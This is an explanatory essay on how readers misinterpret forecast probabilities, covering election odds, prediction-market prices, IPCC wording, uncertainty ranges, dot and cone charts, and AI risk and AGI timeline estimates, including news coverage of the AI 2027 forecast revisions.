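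*The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, with 2,934 French people surveyed in the days before the 2022 presidential election. Some saw The Economist's projected vote shares, some saw each candidate's chance of reaching the second round, some saw a verbal description of that chance, and others saw a combination or nothing. Without a forecast, most people overestimated the candidates' vote shares. Seeing only the projected shares lowered expectations of Emmanuel Macron's share by nearly 5 points, while seeing only the chances raised them by about as much, making them less accurate than if people had seen no forecast.

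But voters may care more about which candidates advance than about exact vote shares. Only the groups that saw both the shares and the chances became significantly better at naming the two finalists. In Westwood's study, however, people who saw both gave estimates of the chance of winning that were further from the forecast than those of people who saw only the win probability. The two results are compatible, because picking the likely winners is easier than estimating their chances.

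### Reading a market price

Many people now see election probabilities in the form of prediction market prices. Pew Research Center explains that traders in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance. News organisations sometimes show these odds on the same screens as poll results, according to Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes*. A viewer may then see 60% for a candidate in both the poll and the market, even though 60% of the vote is a large lead and a 60% chance of winning leaves the result fairly uncertain.

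Even some people who trade in these markets find the numbers confusing. Sah, Markant and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty*, collected about 12,000 posts from a Reddit forum for users of the market Kalshi and found 360 with relevant charts. Of the 66 extracts they labelled from the posts and comments, 32 concerned what a value on a chart meant. Some users wondered why the percentages for a set of outcomes did not add up to 100%. Another user explained that each percentage was usually the last traded price or the midpoint between current offers. Such prices need not add up to 100%. One person complained that a screen showed 42% beside a cash value based on a different price. People tend to post when something puzzles them, so these counts can't show how common the confusion is among users, let alone among television viewers.

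Taking the price as a probability also introduces a small error. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) compares prices with outcomes on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. It reports that contracts priced from about 4 to 45 cents paid out less often than their prices implied, and those from 50 to 99 cents more often. For long shots the gap was only a few tenths of a percentage point, whereas mistaking a price for a vote share could mislead a reader by tens of points.

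### What would be the margin of an AI catastrophe?

An election forecaster who worries that a win probability will mislead voters can also publish the forecast vote share, a measure voters already know. A p(doom) is usually published alone, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and no familiar equivalent of vote share measures how close humanity came.

Expected deaths do not describe the likely outcome the way a forecast vote share does. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote thinks the real result will be close to 52%. A 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive comes to 800 million expected deaths, but someone who gives extinction that chance does not think about 800 million people will die. They expect either eight billion deaths or, with 90% probability, perhaps none. Expected deaths are useful for comparing policies, but as a description of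 the future they would probably confuse people more than the 10% does.

Probabilities for several levels of harm, like those in the LEAP survey, give some idea of how likely small and large disasters are, roughly as a vote share and a win probability together describe an election. Timeline estimates are easier to present this way, since a forecaster can give both a median year and the probability that the event happens by a particular date.

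The specific error that Westwood and Urminsky measured doesn't apply to p(doom), because there is no vote margin for readers to exaggerate. But readers may well still turn an unfamiliar percentage into a familiar one. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance, assuming rapid AI progress, of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people. A hurried reader could easily combine the two figures into a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

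### "Half of AI researchers say 10%"

News about expert surveys often puts a share of people and a probability in the same sentence. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that half of the more than 700 AI academics and researchers surveyed had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

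The 10% came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. It was the median answer to a version of the extinction question about losing control of AI, which only some of the 700 respondents answered. The essay's phrase "from future AI systems" sounds more like the broader version about AI advances, which had a median of 5%. Readers had no way to know this, or that neither version gave a time frame.

"Half" fairly describes a median, at least for the people who answered that version. The same median would also have supported the headline "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or less". That headline sounds reassuring, while the original sounds like a warning, and neither shows how much the researchers' estimates varied.

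The sentence also contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. Someone who remembers only the first may think the chance of extinction is 50%, and someone who attaches the second to the researchers may think that 10% of them expect extinction. These claims would differ even if the average estimate were the same. In one hypothetical group of 100 researchers, everyone agrees that extinction has a 10% chance. In another, ten are certain it will happen and ninety are certain it won't. The average probability is 10% in both groups, but nobody in the first expects extinction, while a tenth of the second does.

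In Westwood's study, 8.6% of people confused a chance with a share of votes, so the figure does not estimate how many readers would make these swaps. It would be safer to drop "half" and write, "The typical researcher who answered this question put the chance at 10%."

### Reading 10% as "no"

Readers can also treat a probability as a yes or a no. On election day in 2016, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Trump's win shocked many people on both sides, Messing wrote for Good Authority, and critics accused the forecasters of getting it wrong. Westwood and colleagues suggest that people think about single events in qualitative terms, so they take an 85% chance as a prediction that the candidate will win.

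The criticism was reasonable for the 99% forecast. But FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 28% chance, slightly higher than the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. His victory was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's, so it was strong evidence for FiveThirtyEight's over Princeton's. People who rounded both forecasts to "Clinton will win" missed this. Silver may have encouraged this rounding by writing that she would "most likely" win.

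People can also judge a prediction right or wrong by the outcome it names. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) divides statements such as "there is a 75% chance that Denver will win" into a predicted outcome and a number. The same belief could be stated as a 25% chance that Denver will lose. Likewise, a 10% chance that AI causes extinction by 2036 is a 90% chance that it doesn't. If humanity is still here in 2037, many people will probably remember the 10% version as a failed prediction, even though the forecaster expected survival.

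When Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, right-wing influencers alleged fraud, citing prediction market odds that had favoured him to advance, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). They had treated a probable result as a certain one and blamed the vote count when it didn't happen. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article about surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. A run of upsets can be evidence of bad odds, but only if the favourites that won are counted too. The Polymarket data suggest that favourites there generally win slightly more often than their prices imply, though elections could be an exception.

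These stories about public reactions show that rounding happens, but not how often. Westwood's respondents did the opposite when they had to give a number, moving an 87% chance towards 50%. Perhaps people keep some doubt when they give a percentage in a survey but not when they talk about who will win.

Specialists also round low probabilities down to zero. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recommends publishing win probabilities as a continuous measure of uncertainty, yet also suggests that readers can rule out candidates below 5%. If the probabilities are accurate, candidates given just under 5% will win about one race in twenty. Pollsters may find that rate of surprises acceptable, but readers who applied the same cutoff to AI would dismiss any extinction risk just below 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate.

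Whether a small probability is safe to ignore depends on what happens if the event occurs. Westwood and colleagues remark that most people would take an umbrella if forecasters gave a 35% chance of rain. Those people needn't believe it will rain, because they have compared the nuisance of carrying an umbrella with that of getting wet. A reader who rounds 10% down to "no" doesn't make that comparison.

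## Words, ranges and charts that show uncertainty

People who publish forecasts often worry that a bare percentage looks more exact than it is, or that readers will round it to yes or no. Many replace the number with a word, put a range around it, restate it as a count of possible outcomes or draw a chart. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on climate reports, official statistics and elections. How far their results apply to AI depends on the source of the uncertainty, which for a p(doom) is usually one person's judgement.

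### Words instead of numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, states many of its conclusions using verbal probabilities such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Its reports list the official meaning of each term.

To find out whether readers understand the terms as intended, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values it could mean. One group had no definitions. Another could open the official list at any time by clicking a button. Few people in either group gave a range that lay wholly within the official one:

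| Term and official meaning | Ranges that fit, without the list | Ranges that fit, with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, since someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 2% to 12% failed it. But about half the people in both groups gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. Most also put some of the terms in the wrong order.

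The researchers had changed four of the sentences to balance the terms, which produced awkward statements like "it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent". Double negatives can confuse readers, but that doesn't seem to explain the results, because answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues), a much larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, had a similar result. One group read IPCC sentences with the list of definitions, and the other saw the numbers beside the words each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the official meanings in general, and 40% did when people had the numbers. For "very unlikely", the figure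 rose from about 16% to 32%, according to results in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). In every sample, people took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Printing the number beside the word helps more than putting it in a list elsewhere in the report. Even so, about 60% of the estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. The people who gave those estimates probably saw the range but chose a number between what the authors meant and what they themselves believed. FERN reports that one of the researchers thought people's opinions had affected how they read the sentences. The election respondents who read that a candidate had an 87% chance and put it at 70% may have done the same.

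The official definitions are also part of the problem. Budescu argues that the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than what people ordinarily mean by those phrases. He and three colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the terms, then checked them against the answers of Australian and British readers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. But the new ranges are less precise, because readers are more likely to interpret a broad term correctly but learn less from it.

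Words are a poor choice for AI risk estimates. Readers interpret words for low probabilities as higher than intended, so calling a 1% risk "very unlikely" will probably leave many of them with a much higher number in mind. The severity of an event also affects how people interpret the word, according to earlier research that Budescu and colleagues cite, and no event is more severe than extinction. Official definitions also differ. The US intelligence standard used in an experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so an analyst could apply it to a 15% risk that a climate scientist would have to call "unlikely".

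On the IPCC scale, a probability just over 10% counts as "unlikely". A newspaper could therefore have replaced Hubinger's figure with a word and accurately reported that an Anthropic researcher thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone within a decade. That report would have left out how high the estimate is, which is the only reason it is news. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Union's food safety authority, reports that researchers consistently criticise using such words alone.

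### Ranges and vague caveats

A numeric range keeps the original figure and adds limits, as in "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Scientists and officials often leave the limits out because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

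In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work in the UK at 1,484,000. Some people saw only that figure, others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". The averages below combine the three topics. Both trust scores are on a scale from 1 to 7, while the uncertainty score averages a 7-point question and a 10-point slider:

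| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain, as it should, without a significant loss of trust in either the number or its source. The caveat reduced trust in both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they did find that the range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source. Neither version ever significantly raised trust, so these results don't support the hope that being open about uncertainty will win readers over.

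The comparison is a little unfair to words. A reader told only that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether it might be off by 1% or by half, so it is sensible to trust the figure less. Leaving out the size of the error may be more of a problem than using words. But when the researchers used the softer wording "an estimated 116,000", people saw the number as no more uncertain than a plain 116,000.

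In the second experiment, the researchers halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed that there was a range but apparently paid little attention to its width, perhaps because they didn't know what a wide range for unemployment looks like. Readers of AI estimates are in much the same position, so "8% to 12%" and "1% to 50%" could leave more similar impressions than they should.

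A field experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019 gave similar results. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Readers shown a range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change. The respondents had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so they may have been more accepting of uncertainty than most people.

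### Measured facts and future events

The UK had a definite number of unemployed people in spring 2017, but statisticians could only estimate it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, which more information could in principle remove. Forecasters also have to allow for chance and for events that have not happened yet. People might forgive them for not knowing the future, or might take their forecasts less seriously from the start.

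In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) compared responses to an estimate of current Covid-19 deaths and a forecast of future ones, early in the pandemic. They told some of 2,309 people in the UK that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and told others to expect about 591 a day in the coming week. Some people also saw a range, which was 439 to 698 for the past week and 371 to 1,081 for the coming one. People saw the forecast as more uncertain than the estimate of current deaths, even when the forecast had no range. Adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either number or its source, but a vague caveat reduced trust in the number.

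The same team's survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, which used a current hospital statistic, was large enough to detect a small effect. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which people who saw a range for future deaths had less trust in scientists generally. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

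AI Impacts summarised the 2020 experiments in its *Paper Summary* as showing that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for unemployment figures, and the Covid results extend it to forecasts a week ahead. Extending it to a p(doom) is a bigger step. The Covid range came from a model, and anyone could compare it with the death count a week later, whereas the main doubt about a p(doom) is whether there is good evidence for any number at all. Kerr and colleagues call doubt about the underlying evidence indirect uncertainty, and they deliberately left it out of their experiments.

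The meaning of a range around a p(doom) is also less clear. "5% to 20%" could describe the spread of several experts' answers, one person's estimates under two scenarios, or the range within which that person's opinion usually varies. No later event can show that the true probability was inside the range, because extinction will either happen or not. A range of years is easier to understand, since the year in which AI reaches a stated capability will fall inside or outside it. Anyone who publishes a range should therefore say what varies across it, especially when the range is for a probability.

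### Counts, dots and falling balls

Election forecasters usually simulate an election thousands of times, with different polling errors and late changes each time. A candidate's win probability is the share of simulations in which that candidate wins. A forecaster can state it as a count, such as "wins 73 of 100 possible outcomes". They can also draw 100 dots arranged by vote share, so that readers see how often the candidate wins and by how much.

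Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, tried several such displays during the 2022 US midterm elections. They built a working forecast of the races for state governor, simulated the results 20,000 times per update and put the forecasts on a professional-looking website. Each participant saw one of four displays:

- a single set of 100 dots for the race
- a separate set of dots for each candidate
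- a shaded interval of likely vote shares for each candidate
- an animation in which balls bounce down a board of pegs and pile up at the bottom, like the game Plinko from American television

Of the 1,327 people who joined the study in October, 884 stayed until after the election.

In preliminary interviews, 12 of 13 people connected marks such as dots with real things, including votes, districts and polls, so the researchers labelled each dot as one election outcome. Misreading the dots this way would be more serious in a chart about extinction. If 10 of 100 dots are red, a reader could easily take the dots for people and conclude that AI is expected to kill a tenth of humanity.

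The same forecast affected people differently depending on the display. The pair of intervals generally had the strongest effects on emotions, trust and intention to take part. In one comparison, people who saw the intervals rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the single set of dots. Their comments suggest a reason. Of 258 responses about the intervals, 76 mentioned that votes matter in a close race, compared with 30 of 264 about the single set of dots. Two overlapping bars probably make a race look closer. People found the falling balls less credible, and 32 of 278 responses described them as unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections.

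Trust rose after people saw the forecasts, by 0.50 points when a Democrat was the favourite and by 0.82 when a Republican was. These increases are hard to interpret because participants rated their trust in election forecasts in general in the first survey and in this particular forecast in the second, and the study had no control group that saw no forecast. The study is better evidence about the differences between displays. It also suggests that many readers may miss explanations of method, since mouse movements suggested that over 60% of participants might never have scrolled to the section on how the forecast worked.

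The follow-up, *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), tested whether trust survives a forecast that appears to fail. In three experiments, 498 people went through ten imaginary presidential elections, and the favourite lost in two of them. After each election, they chose which of several forecasting websites, each with a different display, to use for the next one. One display was plain text, similar to "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a range of likely electoral votes.

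| Experiment | Share choosing each display after the last election |
|---|---|
| First (300 people) | Text 44%, dots 37%, intervals 18% |
| Second (119 people) | Dots 66%, falling balls 34% |
| Third (79 people) | Text 56%, dots 44% |

A sentence with a count in it did at least as well as any of the charts, but people rated all the displays similarly for accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness. The researchers also tried roughly doubling the spread of the forecasts, because people tend to overlook uncertainty, and marking the actual result on the chart after each election. Neither made much difference on average, but a win for the favourite consistently raised trust.

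These experiments measured trust, and people can trust a display without understanding it well. They often said that they had picked a website because it seemed accurate or was easy to read. AI risk poses a further difficulty because nobody will see ten rounds of extinction forecasts and their results. In the midterm study, the most common reason people gave for trusting a forecast before the election was that it matched what they already believed. Readers of a p(doom) may keep judging it that way, since they will have no results to change their minds.

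### When there were no runs

"AI kills everyone in 10 of 100 runs" is an honest description of a forecast only if someone ran a simulation. In a simulated election forecast, the count is the number of runs in which a candidate won. The model can still be badly wrong about the world. A dot chart of the 2016 forecast that gave Clinton a 99% chance would have put 99 of 100 dots on her side, and she lost. But readers can at least ask what went into the model and how well it predicted earlier elections.

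Hubinger reported no simulation, so a writer who expressed his estimate as a number of "runs" would be inventing a method for him. "In 10 of 100 possible futures" is not much better, since it suggests that someone listed the futures and counted them. A comparison with a known chance conveys his confidence without implying how he reached his estimate. For example, a writer could say that Hubinger considers extinction within ten years at least as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 10 red and 90 white ones.

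A forecaster might also build a model of AI progress, run it 10,000 times, and accurately report that superintelligence arrived by 2030 in a tenth of the runs. If the inputs were the forecaster's guesses, the report should say so in the same sentence, because running the model many times shows what the guesses imply but doesn't make them more accurate.

Dots can still be useful for a personal judgement when the forecaster is considering several outcomes. A display of 100 dots for the hypothetical forecaster from the first section would have 2 black dots for extinction, 3 red for a collapse of civilisation with survivors, 10 orange for people losing control to AI and 85 grey. A reader could quickly see how much her p(doom) depends on what counts as doom. The caption should state that each dot represents one percentage point of her confidence, not a person or a simulation.

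A hundred dots are too few to show very small risks. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which is less than half a dot. A chart would need 1,000 dots to show this as about 4, and a sentence is probably simpler.

### Hurricane cones and AI arrival dates

Weather forecasters often show the possible paths of a hurricane as a cone on a map. It starts at the storm's current position and widens with time, because a forecast for Friday is less certain than one for tomorrow. The US National Hurricane Center has traditionally set the width so that about two-thirds of its recent forecast errors would fall inside. The cone covers only the likely position of the storm's centre.

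The cone on a hurricane forecast map shows the probable path of the storm's centre. People commonly misread it in two ways. Some think the widening cone means the storm is growing. Others assume that a town just outside the cone is safe, but the centre fairly often leaves the cone, and wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre even when it stays inside.

A fan chart shows uncertainty in a similar way, with a band that widens around a central line. If the chart plots AI capability over future years, a reader might mistake the widening band for growing power or danger, when it only means that the forecaster is less sure about later years. This mistake is even easier to make with AI than with a storm, because the central line usually rises too. The top edge climbs partly because the forecaster expects progress and partly because they are unsure how much.

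The edge of a bar can also mislead people about dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2029 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2060. A bar from 2029 to 2060 then shows an 80% interval. Readers may take its left end as the earliest possible date, although the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by then. The forecaster also sees a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2060 or never.

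The 7 years from 2029 to 2036 have 40% of the probability, and so do the 24 years after that, which makes an average year in the first period more than three times as likely as one in the second. An evenly shaded bar makes all these years look equally likely.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive covers only that milestone. Weaker systems could cause serious harm years earlier, just as a storm can do damage far from its centre. A reader who sees 2036 at the middle of the chart should not assume that AI will have little effect until then.

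Writers can avoid most of these problems by giving the three dates and their probabilities in a sentence. A chart could instead show a line rising from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2036 and 90% in 2060, which has no edge that readers could mistake for a limit. Readers might still misread the line, for instance as a measure of how advanced AI will be, so it would need testing too.

### The devices compared

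The last column combines the experimental results with the differences between AI estimates and the forecasts that researchers have tested.

| Device | What it gains | Likely misreading | Fit for AI estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | Easy to read, no false precision | Very different numbers, mostly too close to 50% | Poor |
| Word with a number beside it | More readers get the intended meaning | Many still settle on a number outside the range | Fair |
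| Vague caveat | Readers notice the doubt | The error could be any size, so trust falls | Poor |
| Number with a range | Shows limits at little cost in trust | Readers overlook the width | Good for dates; for a p(doom), only if the writer explains the range |
| Count of outcomes in a sentence | Simple, and trusted in election tests | Someone ran a simulation | Good for models; for judgements, use a comparison such as balls in a bag |
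| Dots | Show several outcomes together | Dots stand for people or votes | Good for levels of harm, with a clear caption |
| Falling balls | Show how chance produces a spread | The forecast is a game | Poor |
| Cone or fan chart | Shows that later years are less certain | Width means growth, and the edge is a limit | Risky unless dates and probabilities are on the chart |

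## Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive

Timeline estimates often reach the public as a single year, although the forecaster has spread her probability over many years and picked one to represent them. Most readers find a year easier to understand than a percentage, but it can mislead them. The years people encounter in daily life mostly mark scheduled events, such as an election or the end of a mortgage, so a forecast of superintelligence "in 2030" sounds as if it were scheduled too.

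A p(doom) with a stated deadline is a single number, but a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is usually a spread of dates. Anyone who reports that spread as one date has to choose among reasonable midpoints, such as the median and the mode, which can lie years apart. A forecaster known for a particular year can also look wrong as soon as that year ends, whereas if humanity survives the next ten years, Hubinger's 10% will look only slightly worse than a rival's 1%.

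### One forecast, three headlines

Suppose a forecaster estimates at the end of 2026 how long it will take for superintelligence to arrive. The wait can't be shorter than zero but could be very long, so her probabilities have a long tail on the late side. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such a belief. Say her median wait *m* is 6 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.8. Then:

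mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 6 × 0.527 ≈ 3.2 years

mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 6 × 1.377 ≈ 8.3 years

80% interval = *m* × e^(±1.28σ) ≈ 2.2 to 16.7 years

The mode is the peak of the curve, and the mean is the average wait, weighted by probability. Counting from the end of 2026, these give three different years:

| Summary | Date | Headline it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Early 2030 | "Superintelligence most likely in 2030" |
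| Median | Start of 2033 | "Even chance of superintelligence by 2033" |
| Mean | Early 2035 | "Superintelligence expected in 2035" |

The 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2043, so an editor could also write "as soon as 2029" or "may be 17 years away". All of these headlines are accurate, but someone who read the 2030 headline last month and the 2035 headline today would think the forecaster had become much less worried.

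Calling a year "most likely" is a weak claim when the probability is spread over many years. The forecaster gives 2030 a probability of about 11%, barely more than 2029 or 2031. The chance that the peak of her curve passes without superintelligence is Φ(σ) = Φ(0.8), or about 79%, and it rises with her uncertainty. So by her own forecast, anyone who knows only her most likely date will probably see her miss it.

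Her median will also move later as time passes without superintelligence. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, she has to drop the 31% probability she gave to its arriving by then, which moves her median from the start of 2033 to early 2035 even if she has learned nothing else. A reporter could call this a two-year delay, although it follows from what she believed in 2026.

The lognormal curve assumes that superintelligence arrives eventually. If a forecaster allows any chance that it never will, her forecast has no finite mean, but it still has a median as long as that chance is below 50%. This is another good reason to prefer the median when a report has room for only one date.

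### What the year in *AI 2027* meant

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI forecast of recent years, shows how these summaries get mixed up. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published this detailed story about the near future in April 2025. During 2027, its fictional AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. Humans stay in control in one of the story's two endings. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reports that it had more than a million readers within weeks, including US Vice President JD Vance.

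The year in the title of *AI 2027* was originally Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the AGI forecasts that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have made since 2018. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland confirms that the story roughly followed this date.

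By February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. The authors considered setting the story about a year later but decided that rewriting it would take too long and hardly change its implications. Lifland's median at publication was 2031, so the year in the title was earlier than either man's median for AGI. Co-author Scott Alexander hinted at this in the subtitle of his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*: "Or maybe 2028".

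Some readers understandably took 2027 as the central forecast of AI 2027. The year in the title was the mode of the forecast, not the median, but this was explained in a footnote. In the main text, AI 2027 calls the scenario "our best guess", and a box about the events of 2027 says they represent "roughly our median guess". The second phrase apparently refers to how fast AI would improve once it began to speed up its own development, because the box goes on to say that this could happen up to five times slower or faster. But it is easy to read the phrase as referring to the date. Even Rodriguez's sympathetic introduction gives 2027 as Kokotajlo's median at publication.

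Lifland argues that writing out a concrete hypothesis, as AI 2027 does, is valuable even when that hypothesis is unlikely, because vague stories are more likely to be true but commit their authors to less. A story also has to be set at some time. But a month-by-month narrative with a year in its title gives readers a much stronger impression of the date than of the uncertainty around it.

In November 2025, "AI 2027" added a note to its introduction explaining that its authors did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

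### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their medians several times since publication. The April 2026 dates below apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
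| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to later dates, partly because he and his colleagues corrected their model and then built a new one. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected. They rely heavily on measurements by METR, a research group that tracks the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

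In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. A reader's comment on the project's blog quotes the new charts for Kokotajlo. His median for AGI was November 2028, about half a year earlier than in April, but his modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. An editor could accurately have written either "AI expert brings forecast forward", based on the median, or "AI expert pushes forecast back", based on the mode.

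The August update also changed what the dates mean. From then on, each date was an estimate of when AGI would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them. Kokotajlo's November 2028 median is therefore a conditional estimate. Unless he thinks a slowdown is impossible, his unconditional median should be later. Nobody can say how much of the change since April is due to the new definition.

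Taken at face value, though, the August median is within a few months of his median at publication. Over 16 months, he moved his forecast later by about two and a half years and then most of the way back. A reader who saw a headline about only one of these changes would have a poor idea of what he now believes.

### How the January revision became news

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) described a move from 2027 to the early 2030s. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, reposted in January 2026, opened with the boldest claim, that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would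 end in April 2027. It gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence. The scenario was published in April 2025, and in it officials and company staff are still arguing in October 2027 about whether to stop using a dangerous AI system.

The outlets were right that Kokotajlo's dates had moved later. He had written in November that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But AI Futures Project objects that several of them compared his old mode with a new figure of a different kind. In the worked example, a reporter who compared the forecaster's mode with her median would see a three-year delay in superintelligence, from 2030 to 2033, even if she had not changed her mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, but a reader who compared 2034 with the 2027 in the scenario's title would see a delay of seven.

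The new figure was also not exactly a median, because the group's website displayed the date from a single run of its model with every input set to its median value. That date can differ from the median of many runs with varying inputs. Suppose superintelligence requires two consecutive stages, each with a constant chance of finishing in any given month and a median duration of 3 years. Adding the medians gives 6 years, but the median for the whole process is about 7.3 years, because a long delay in either stage prolongs the whole process.

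Several outlets also mistook the date displayed on the website for Kokotajlo's estimate. The default settings were Lifland's, and Lifland expects AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does. This is probably where the 2034 date came from. The website identified the settings as Lifland's in a corner of the page, but visitors looking for Kokotajlo's current view could easily miss this.

The forecasters accept some of the blame. They call the comparison of an old mode with a new figure "wrong, but tricky", since they had not prominently displayed their new mode or old medians. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and published a table with modes and medians side by side. In the comments on a copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them says that the group wrote to each publication's general contact address, and that only one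 replied, denying that anything in its article was wrong.

A more basic error was to turn a forecast about capability into a forecast of doom. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens with an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The group's model forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities and gives no date for human extinction. In the same comments, a reader asked how the authors' p(doom) had changed over the period, and was told that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out. A later date might lower the risk by leaving more time to prepare, but the headlines implied that a change in the date was the same thing as a change in the risk.

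The group's next big publication could cause a new misunderstanding. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. This time the year in the title is a policy target. Someone who remembers the earlier title and the headlines about a delay may well conclude that the group has moved its prediction 13 years later.

### Do nearer dates worry people more?

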